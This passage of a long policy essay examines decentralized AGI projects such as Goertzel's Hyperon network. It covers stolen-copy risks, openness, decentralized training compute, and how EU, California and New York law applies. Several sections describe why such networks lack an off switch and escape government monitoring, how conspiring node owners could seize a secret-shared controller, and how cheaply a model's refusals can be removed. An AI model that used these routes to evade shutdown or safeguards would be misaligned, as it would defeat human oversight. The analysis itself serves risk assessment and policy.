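But a stolen copy can fall further behind the network and still become dangerous. Suppose the network has a capability of 100 and grows by 10% a month, while the copy starts at 50, grows by 5% a month and can cause a catastrophe once it reaches 200. The copy reaches 200 in about 28 months, when the network is at roughly 1,500. The network's lead helps only if its members can turn it into a defence, and Goertzel doubts that they always could in biology.

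The copy might not fall behind. If the network publishes its improvements, the copy's owners can adopt them the same day. If the network keeps them secret, its lead depends on the same secrecy that Goertzel criticizes in the closed labs.

Long (2024) argues in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that payment can attract more machines to a network than any company owns. Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts of power on average in 2022, around 70 times what would be needed to run the 350,000 AI chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. The comparison is loose because mining machines can't train a model and miners barely need to communicate. Kryś and colleagues expect the owners of the largest data centres to stay ahead, partly because they can quickly adopt any useful method that decentralized groups invent.

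### If AGI needs giant data centres

If AGI does need giant computers, the argument's first premise is false. Goertzel accepts that governments could then, in principle, monitor and limit AGI, and that locking it down would be a real option. His network might still have advantages over a company, but he could no longer claim that there is no alternative to decentralized AGI.

There is little evidence that AGI can do without large data centres. Goertzel, in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a recruiting post for a new organization, writes that ten times as much training computing now brings only about a twofold improvement on benchmarks, and not in the kinds of generalization that matter for AGI. GPT-6 Astra's scores on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar are hard to reconcile with his claim about generalization. *All Watched Over* (2026) describes a trend towards bigger systems in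 ever larger data centres. Even if the gains from scaling were running out, that wouldn't show that Hyperon works on modest hardware, since nobody has built a Hyperon system with anything like human-level intelligence.

The first step is also partly circular. Goertzel writes that the chokepoint is gone "in the world this architecture brings about". If the need for giant computers now keeps AGI out of the wrong hands, a team that removes that need creates the danger its network is meant to contain. His best reply is that somebody will find a method that doesn't need them anyway, and that it would be better if those people had planned for it. That is a prediction about other researchers, and if it is wrong, his project will have needlessly removed a safeguard.

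Being able to build AGI from published ideas on ordinary machines would also help the defectors, because they could build a different AGI without having to steal Hyperon's hidden controller.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers both possibilities. If everyone has the same algorithms, Bostrom expects computing power to decide who is strongest, so open code would favour governments and the rich. If software is the obstacle instead, openness helps small groups. For example, if one group is ten times the size of another and both work in secret, each has to make every discovery itself. A group's odds of winning might then rise with the square of its size, which gives the small group about a 1% chance. If both start from shared ideas and need only one more insight, the odds might be proportional to size, and the small group's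 chance rises to 9%. Goertzel's preferred world, with shared ideas and ordinary hardware, therefore gives a small group an unusually good chance of building AGI first.

### Earlier versions of the argument

In 2012 the case for openness rested on intuition. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) distrusted any elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone, and pointed out that outsiders can seize a closed project and insiders can defect from it. They also expected public code to receive more criticism. They admitted that terrorists might fork an open project, but found some reassurance in how seldom terrorist groups include people who can turn advanced public knowledge into working technology. This reassurance weakens as AI improves, because a capable system could supply the missing skills.

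Goertzel and Pitt hoped that a society of AGIs would correct any member that went wrong, but conceded that this would fail if one suddenly became far more intelligent than the rest. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* similarly argues that openness suits a slow rise past human intelligence but not a sudden one. The 2026 essay argues in reply that readable improvements are safer at any speed. But people would have very little time to read them if the leap took only a weekend.

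The 2012 paper also advised building AGI soon, while computers were still slow enough for ethical thinking to keep up. Computers have since become much faster, and Hyperon is still unfinished.

Bostrom was writing about published code and research, not blockchains. He separated the problem of making an AI do what its designers intend from the problem of ensuring that the people who control it use it for the common good. Openness looked mostly harmful for the first problem. If a safety method needs six months of work after the AI is ready, a developer with a long lead can wait, but one in a close race would lose the lead to someone less careful. More competitors make this worse, as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. If each team has a 5% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 23% with five teams and 92% with fifty.

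Bostrom also doubted that having many AIs would keep any one of them in check, since AIs built from the same code may share the same flaw. That concern applies to a network whose agents all use Hyperon's reasoning engine. One argument for openness is that outsiders may help more with safety than with capability, because developers fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works.

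Openness did better on the second problem because it makes a small group less likely to monopolize the benefits. The paper's most attractive option is partial openness, in which a project shares its safety methods, goals and plans, and lets outsiders help with safety, but may withhold its code as AI becomes more advanced. That would provide some of the observability Goertzel wants without giving everyone a system to copy.

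### Power in few hands

Many supporters of decentralization mainly fear an AI that obeys its makers, rather than one that escapes their control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario that its author calls speculative. The first project to build a superintelligence might quickly automate nearly the whole economy, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. For a time, that project would decide what happened to the world. Someone who finds this likely could reasonably accept a good deal of risk from open systems to prevent it.

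Goertzel thinks that any AGI infrastructure a single faction can capture will almost certainly be captured, and cites OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a company with investors. The new organization would therefore have a foundation with "irrevocable governance" over its mission and its open-source code. Rules that nobody can revoke make a takeover harder, but they make mistakes just as hard to correct. The foundation would also put a small group of people in charge.

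Other writers share the fear of concentrated power but propose different remedies. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects that a handful of companies increasingly decide who may work at the frontier. But Konwinski takes the danger of biological weapons seriously, rejects "openness at all costs" and calls for a well-funded research commons. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies with shareholders all over the world build AGI under government rules. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that open weights increase competition, help poorer regions adapt advanced models and give more people a say in how AI is governed, but that these benefits don't settle whether to release a particular model.

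The fear of concentrated power is a stronger argument against a single unchecked owner than for having no owner. Under Bostrom's shareholder model, the gains would be spread, and a company could still withdraw a faulty system. Power can also become concentrated in networks, particularly where voting power depends on token holdings. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) considers an AGI that emerges from many cooperating agents and warns that anyone who captured their shared infrastructure could switch off its safety mechanisms or use them as weapons.

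### No recall and no off switch

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, close an account, fix a safeguard or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the company loses these powers over any copy that someone downloads. If a test reveals a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can do little more than publish a warning. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that developers should release models in tiers and withhold any model they can't release safely.

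Supporters of openness reply that the closed labs' control is weaker than it looks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that determined attackers already trick closed models into helping them or train imitations on the models' answers, while open weights let anyone check a developer's safety claims. The paper treats the net effect as an empirical question but predicts that defenders will gain more because most users act in good faith. That argument is persuasive for harms that people can repair, such as most software flaws, but much less so for an engineered virus, where one malicious user in a million may be enough. A company that discovers a trick for misusing its closed model can also block it for every user, whereas the owner of a downloaded copy never has to install the fix.

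A decentralized network could be harder to regulate than an ordinary open-weight model. Anyone who wants to run a large open model for many users still needs specialized computers, usually in a data centre, and a government can find those. Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network might offer no obvious point at which to intervene and nobody clearly accountable. If it did serious harm, the programmers could say they only wrote the code, the machine owners that they only rented out hardware, and the token holders that they each had only a fraction of a vote.

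Long calls the lack of a way to halt such a model the "No-Off Problem", but argues that decentralized training would still reduce overall risk because it is more transparent than training in a closed lab and distributes control and access. Pluralis's own design removes part of that transparency by keeping the finished weights hidden, though the code and data are open. Contributors would also lose income by switching the model off, because they would own shares in it and it earns money only while the network runs.

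Goertzel told DL News that ASI:Chain's safeguards include voting by delegated stake and time locks, which delay approved changes. The delay gives honest members time to notice a malicious change, but it also postpones an emergency shutdown unless the designers make an exception.

His secret-sharing scheme might do better, although he presents it mainly as a protection against copying. Suppose the network splits the hidden controller among 100 machines, and any 67 of them can run it. The controller stops if 34 owners refuse to take part, but 67 owners who conspire can use it as they like or put together a complete copy. Raising the requirement to 90 makes a conspiracy harder and lets 11 owners stop the controller, but those 11 could be saboteurs or blackmailers. Whatever the threshold, a refusal stops only the protected layer. Ordinary reasoning would continue on every machine whose owner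 left it running, using public code that nobody can recall.

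## How much computing power decentralized training has reached

The fact that nobody can switch off a decentralized network matters more if the network can train highly capable models. The largest model known to have been trained this way is Covenant-72B, which took about a thousandth of the computing used for Grok 4. Grok 4's training run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, is the largest recorded by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends.

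### Slow connections

A language model learns in small steps. At each step, the machines process a batch of text, work out how every parameter should change to predict that text better, and combine their results before going on. Links inside a data centre can carry 3.2 terabits a second. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the machines that trained INTELLECT-1 had at most 4 gigabits a second, one 800th as much.

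Home connections are slower still, with typical upload speeds of around 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that at this speed, sending and receiving one full set of changes to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would take about eight days. The model's training had about 235,000 steps, so exchanging changes at every step would make the whole run last some 5,000 years.

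The main solution is to train separate copies of the model and average them only occasionally. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each machine trains its copy alone for up to 500 steps and then sends only the change in each parameter. Suppose a parameter starts at 10 and reaches 14 on one machine and 12 on another. In the simplest version, the network averages the two changes, 4 and 2, and both machines start the next round from 13.

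Compressing the reports cuts the traffic further. In the Covenant-72B run, each machine trained alone for 30 steps, then divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. A full block would have taken 131,072 bits. The 64 numbers took 896, with 2 bits each for the rounded value and 12 for the position, which made the report 146 times smaller. Combined with sharing only every 30 steps, this cut the traffic about 4,400-fold. Each machine also kept a running record of what it left out and added most of it to the next report, so small changes that continued in the same direction were eventually sent.

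Lidin and colleagues report that, with these methods, the machines trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged results for about 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1's machines were computing 83% of the time when spread across continents and 96% when all were in the United States.

### The cost in efficiency

Decentralized training loses some computing to idle time, but it loses more because the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately. Averaging those copies gives a worse model than training one copy on all the data. Epoch AI estimates that a DiLoCo run on eight machines needs 1.5 times as much computing as a run on one machine to get the same result. If every further eightfold increase in machines multiplies the computing needed by another 1.5, a run on 10,000 machines would need about six times as much as one in a data centre. Nobody has tested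 the method at close to that size.

DiLoCo also requires every participant to hold the whole model. For Covenant-72B, that meant a server with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Steffen Cruz of Macrocosmos, which builds a rival system on Bittensor, puts the cost of such a server at about $50 an hour, or $36,000 a month. Few people could afford to join, even though no approval was required.

Macrocosmos instead splits the model across machines. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a 100-billion-parameter model divided into 16 consecutive parts, each on a single older chip that rents for about $1.25 an hour. The machines must constantly exchange intermediate results, so the team shrank each message from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. Training ran at about 65% of the speed that the same kind of chips would reach side by side. But the chips were in five American data centres, the run did not yet admit untrusted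 outsiders, and the company stopped it after two days because of the cost.

Compression is still improving. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports processing text more than 40 times faster over slow links with no loss of quality. Its experiments involved further training of existing models, which is easier than training a large model from scratch.

### The largest runs

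Training compute is commonly estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model processes the token and about four when the software calculates how to adjust the model. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations, or FLOP. For Marin's model, the table counts only the parameters that are active for any one token.

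| Run | Where | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience (2025) | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Internet | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B (2026) | Internet | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |
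| Marin (2026, planned) | Data centre | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Covenant-72B's token count is an estimate. Participants send in only their changes to the model, so Covenant AI infers how much text they processed from the number of machines and the expected batch size. A 10% error would change the training compute only to about 4.3 or 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The figure for Consilience, a Nous Research model, is a little less certain. Epoch AI puts the top of the range for earlier runs at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would exceed Covenant-72B's total, but the 1.2 trillion tokens that Lidin and colleagues list for Consilience imply about half of Epoch AI's upper figure.

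Covenant-72B had at least 70 participants, but the software accepted work from at most 20 in any round, and from 16.9 on average. Twenty participants had roughly 160 chips between them, while frontier models use tens to hundreds of thousands, as Clark points out.

No larger decentralized run seems to have finished since. Several projects have announced bigger models, but a model's size means little until it is trained on a lot of text. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but was trained with about 1/700 of the computing power. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four machines but gives no token count. When the Teutonic team took over Covenant AI's old subnet, Bittensor's founder, Jacob Steeves, promised a far larger run. TAO Daily quoted his message as "We are going to train 1 Trillion." The team's first model had 8.6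 billion parameters. Its planned successor has 110 billion, but its parameters were still random numbers when greyAll posted a copy in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*.

Teutonic-I avoided the problem of slow connections by having participants train rival versions separately and send only finished models over the internet. Of 2,163 challenges to the current best version, 203 succeeded, so much of the participants' computing probably added nothing to the final model. Dendrite Holdings does not say how many tokens the final model was trained on. A model of Teutonic-I's size would need about 9.3 trillion tokens to match Covenant-72B's training compute.

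Marin, the open project that began at Stanford, got its computing in a more conventional way. A foundation set up by Jensen and Lori Huang donated the computing for its current model, which was due to finish its main training on 1 December 2026, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). If the run went to plan, this one donation supplied five times the computing of the largest decentralized run.

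### A model from 2023

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with older models on seven multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and general knowledge. The figures are percentages of correct answers before any chat training.

| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 80.9 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 77.4 | 81.6 | 82.6 |
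| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 44.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 80.6 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 75.9 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B scores higher than Llama 2 70B on two of the seven tests and averages 69.6%, compared with Llama's 71.3%. It roughly matches a model that Meta released in July 2023, using a little over half as much computing. K2 is a closer comparison for the training method. It is a 65-billion-parameter model trained in an ordinary cluster with about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and it averages 69.3%. This suggests that training over the internet with about 17 machines reduced quality only a little. However, the models were trained on different text, and better text can hide a loss of quality caused by the method.

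Better training text may also explain why Teutonic-I, with about an eighth of the parameters, scores 75.3% on MMLU. The score could also be due to some test questions being in its training data. Dendrite Holdings does not say whether anyone checked for this, and nobody has independently reproduced the scores.

### Whether the networks can catch up

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the compute used in decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier runs was growing about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold every year. Epoch AI put the gap at 1,000-fold and estimated that decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since a 1,000-fold gap would close in five years (4⁵ is 1,024), and five and a half years would close a gap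 of about 2,000-fold. Other assumptions affect the projection more than this discrepancy does.

| Starting gap | Decentralized growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 times | 5 times | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 20 times | 5 times | 5.5 |
| 6,000 (with a sixfold loss of efficiency) | 20 times | 5 times | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 20 times | 6 times | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 times | 5 times | 10.0 |
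| 1,000 | 5 times | 5 times | Never |

The last row is closest to what has happened recently. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, and their technical reports came out about 15 months apart, so the record grew by a factor of about five a year. It does not seem to have grown in the nine months since. The rate of 20 times a year starts from tiny experiments, which are easy to scale up. Still, the recent trend rests on only two or three runs, so a single well-funded project could change it.

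Epoch AI doubts that the networks will catch up this decade, mainly because they would struggle to gather enough chips. It thinks slow connections are the easier problem. It calculates that stronger compression would let a project like INTELLECT-1 train with 64 times as much computing power, and that exchanging results without pausing training would multiply that by four. Together, the two changes would allow about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still some 30 times less than Grok 4. Closing the remaining gap would require methods that nobody has combined at scale.

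Epoch AI uses two precedents for the supply of chips. The first is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. It reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues warn against a direct conversion, because simulating proteins is very different from training a model. The second precedent is Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

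From these precedents, Epoch AI concludes that the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. If they also train for longer, their runs could use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as today's. Epoch AI expects this to sustain the current growth for three to six years, but at 20-fold a year, compute would grow 5,000-fold in only 2.8 years. Frontier compute would grow nearly a hundredfold in that time, so even a network on the scale of Bitcoin would have only about one-twentieth of the compute of a frontier run.

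Another Epoch AI figure understates the gap between decentralized networks and frontier data centres. It puts the speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 1/300 of a frontier data centre's. At that speed, the Covenant-72B run would have taken six days, but it started in September 2025 and was still going in late December. The batch sizes and timings in the technical report imply a speed of about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, less than 1/3,000 of a frontier data centre's.

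The world has plenty of chips. Epoch AI counts the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and each of the largest data centres holds less than 2% of that total. But a decentralized network could use these chips only if their owners preferred it to paying customers, and in a later article Epoch AI expects that the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years.

Reinforcement learning may suit the networks better. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Most of the work is producing the attempts, which scattered machines can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model while a smaller group updates it. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way with more than 800 machines, and the machines making attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the model. Kryś and colleagues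 cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than the model it started from, though the cause is unclear. Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3 in a centralized setting.

### What changes for oversight

Governments can track frontier training partly because it needs huge data centres, which few companies own. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training makes this tracking harder. If a run uses many owners' machines, authorities will find it harder to notice the run or add up its total compute, which matters because some rules apply only above a certain total. They recommend that cloud companies check who their customers are, monitor unusual workloads and share information with each other, and they think work on this is going too slowly.

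The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz are less worried. They told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across many sites, and that these companies' chip purchases and construction projects are easy to follow. Their argument works well for a large company that splits a training run among its own data centres, but less well for a network with hundreds of owners. So far, though, those networks are too small to train a frontier model.

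Decentralized training could also make runs harder to stop. INTELLECT-1's software dropped any machine that sent no signal for six seconds and continued training on the rest. The engineers designed this to survive crashes, but it also means that one owner can't end the training by withdrawing. A few organizations could still have halted either of the two big runs, because both had central points, unlike the peer-to-peer networks that Kryś and colleagues worry about. INTELLECT-1's machines joined one private network and reported to a master server. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their results through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, and a validator chose whose work to use.

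Decentralized training could also spread advanced capabilities to more people. Kryś and colleagues list it among the causes of this spread, along with cheaper hardware, better algorithms and distillation (training one model on another's answers). They think it would matter most if the companies that now publish open weights stopped. They take no position on whether decentralization is good overall, and suggest governments may not need to intervene if the networks stay well behind the frontier and defences improve.

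Kryś and colleagues think controls on hardware remain useful, because low-communication methods change where the chips can be but don't change the number a run needs. Each participant in Covenant-72B's training needed eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips with fast links between them, which supports this view. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on those links and on the chips' memory. Macrocosmos hopes eventually to train large models on home computers, which would make such controls less effective, but its 100-billion-parameter test still used data-centre chips.

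Decentralization may also make it possible to train on data that its owners won't hand over. Owners of car sensor records or security footage, for example, could train a model on their own machines and send back only the changes to the model. Kryś and colleagues think this could make it easier for countries to cooperate, because the data would never cross a border.

Epoch AI expects that watching large data centres will not let governments regulate models small enough for decentralized projects to train. Based on decentralized training so far, these are models that take up to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is enough for a model like Llama 2 70B. Far better models are already free to download.

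## Which laws reach independent and decentralized projects

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which developers must do safety work. The EU presumes that a model needs strict rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the two states' thresholds start at 10²⁶. Independent projects seem to have stayed below both thresholds so far. Covenant-72B, the largest model that a decentralized network is known to have trained, took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Apertus may have come closest to the thresholds. Its developers trained the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under two-thirds of the EU threshold.

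### Europe's two lines

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. It regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. Model developers' duties began in August 2025. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, the main delay was to the rules for high-risk systems, which now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

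*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with turnover below €500 million can therefore be fined up to €15 million, which is far more than most independent projects have ever raised.

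The lower of Europe's two thresholds is 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more compute than that and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. INTELLECT-1, at 6 × 10²² FLOP, falls below the threshold, while Consilience and Covenant-72B are above it. The Commission first proposed a lower figure, but raised it after noticing that its examples below 10²³ FLOP were research models from universities and nonprofits, which it thought unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

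The figure is only a guide. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a smaller model that can do a wide range of tasks well may be. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must write technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

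The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale danger to areas such as public health or security. The provider must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed this threshold, which the provider may know before training starts.

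Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Heavy use of training compute creates a presumption that they do, which the provider can try to rebut, and the Commission can also designate a model that used much less. The Act could therefore reach a cognitive architecture that runs on one ordinary server and never had a large training run, if it matched GPT-6 Astra.

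### The research exemption

The Act exempts models developed and used only for scientific research, and also exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. A professor can therefore build and study an architecture in the laboratory without duties under the Act. The exemption ends when somebody places the model on the EU market, which doesn't require a sale. The Commission's examples include uploading a model to a public site for download.

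However, the Act counts only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The EU's general guide to product rules says occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists should not normally count, but nonprofits can act commercially. Under the guide, this depends on how regularly they supply products and what they intend. A student who posts an experimental model once is probably outside the Act. A start-up that gives away one model to attract customers for the next is probably covered. A nonprofit like Ai2, which regularly releases models for anyone to build on, is a harder case.

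### What open source excuses

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

The technical documentation is the biggest loss for safety because it must describe how the developer tested the model and what the tests found. This is the information most often missing from independent developers' model cards. The Commission reasons that an open release is already transparent. Anyone can examine the weights, but they don't show whether the developer tested for dangerous capabilities.

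To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. The guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require large users to get a separate licence. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence contains such a term, for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has a revenue limit and would fail to qualify for a similar reason. A developer can keep the exemption while forbidding uses that seriously threaten public safety, provided the restriction is proportionate and treats users alike.

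The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model must also be public. The usage information has to cover the model's capabilities and limitations, and the Commission also expects developers to explain the technical means of using it. Some token-network projects may not meet these requirements. Covenant-72B's card leaves out limitations, though its technical report might fill some of the gap. Teutonic-I's release lacks files that people need to use the model.

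Charging for access ends the exemption as well. The Commission gives the example of a model available only on its provider's own site, where users pay or see advertisements. Offering optional paid support for a model that people can freely download does not end the exemption. These examples all concern what users pay, so rewarding contributors with tokens shouldn't matter by itself. Pluralis Research's plan would not qualify, both because the weights are hidden and because users pay.

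### Changing somebody else's model

As a guide, the Commission treats independent developers who modify another company's open model as providers under the Act only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Their documentation, copyright and training-data duties then cover only the changes, unless the original model posed systemic risk, in which case they take on the full set of safety duties.

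A third of the original training compute is a large amount. Nous Research based the largest Hermes 4 model on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To become the provider of that Hermes 4 model under this rule, Nous would have had to use about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train the Llama model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. Training it on 50 billion tokens, a generous amount for teaching a model new behaviour, would take about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of the threshold.

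If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the Commission instead uses a third of its own thresholds, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications currently qualify.

The rule is sensible for the thousands of people who adapt models to summarize legal documents or speak Welsh. It works badly for safety training, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power. A developer can make a model that poses systemic risk answer nearly every request without taking on a provider's obligations to the Commission. Meta remains responsible for its own model, but its duties don't cover the changes Nous made.

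The Commission could depart from the one-third guide, because the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". A company that deliberately weakened safeguards might meet that test with far less compute. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so a small company would have good reason to be surprised by such a decision.

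There is little sign that independent projects are a priority for enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). It is a milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), SB 53 has two tests: whether a developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and whether the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

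A developer that meets only the compute test must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish employees who raise them. Developers that meet both tests must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. Only this richer group can be fined, up to $1 million per violation. A small company that managed to train a frontier model would therefore have duties under the Act but face none of its fines.

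Fine-tuning somebody else's model doesn't make a small company a frontier developer, because the company itself must have used, or intend to use, 10²⁶ operations. SB 1047 would have been somewhat stricter, treating a covered model as new if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is still about 60 times the computing used to train Covenant-72B.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is close to California's law. The bill always targeted large frontier developers, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted while it was pending, but the legislature originally defined them by their spending on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended law uses a $500 million revenue test instead. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, much less than California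 does, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. No university, volunteer group or token network is likely to meet its tests.

A lesser-known California law, described in the Legislature's digest of SB 53, applies to much smaller models. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI systems publicly available to Californians to post documentation about the training data. It has no compute threshold, covers free systems as well as paid ones, and applies again after a substantial modification. Covenant-72B and Hermes 4 plausibly fall under it. Readers can use a list of data sources to judge what a model may have learned, but not whether anyone tested it.

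### What Washington has and hasn't done

Congress has not passed a law that sets safety duties for AI developers or overrides state laws that do. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that was the year's first big attempt at a federal AI law. It would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the freeze covered laws on AI development. Frontier labs would have faced audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named OpenAI,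 Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among these labs, and reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Independent projects would have gained little from a freeze on SB 53, which doesn't apply to them, though the freeze might also have suspended California's training-data law.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It was one of dozens of AI bills before Congress (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard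 has become possible.

The executive branch has moved faster. An order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaims any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models until July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

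Independent projects are too far behind the frontier for this to affect them yet. It would also suit them badly, because a network that shares each new version with hundreds of contributors has in effect already released it, and can't hold a finished model back for 30 days as a company can. American export rules have long exempted most software and information that anyone can freely obtain, which gives open projects more protection than closed ones.

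A restriction on open weights would have affected far more independent and decentralized projects than any compute threshold, since many publish models or build on published ones. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote in September 2026 that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it" in the previous six weeks. A ban would have raised a constitutional question, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2000, in a case about encryption, that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Model weights are billions of numbers that no human wrote or can read, and nobody knows whether that protection extends to them.

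### Four cases

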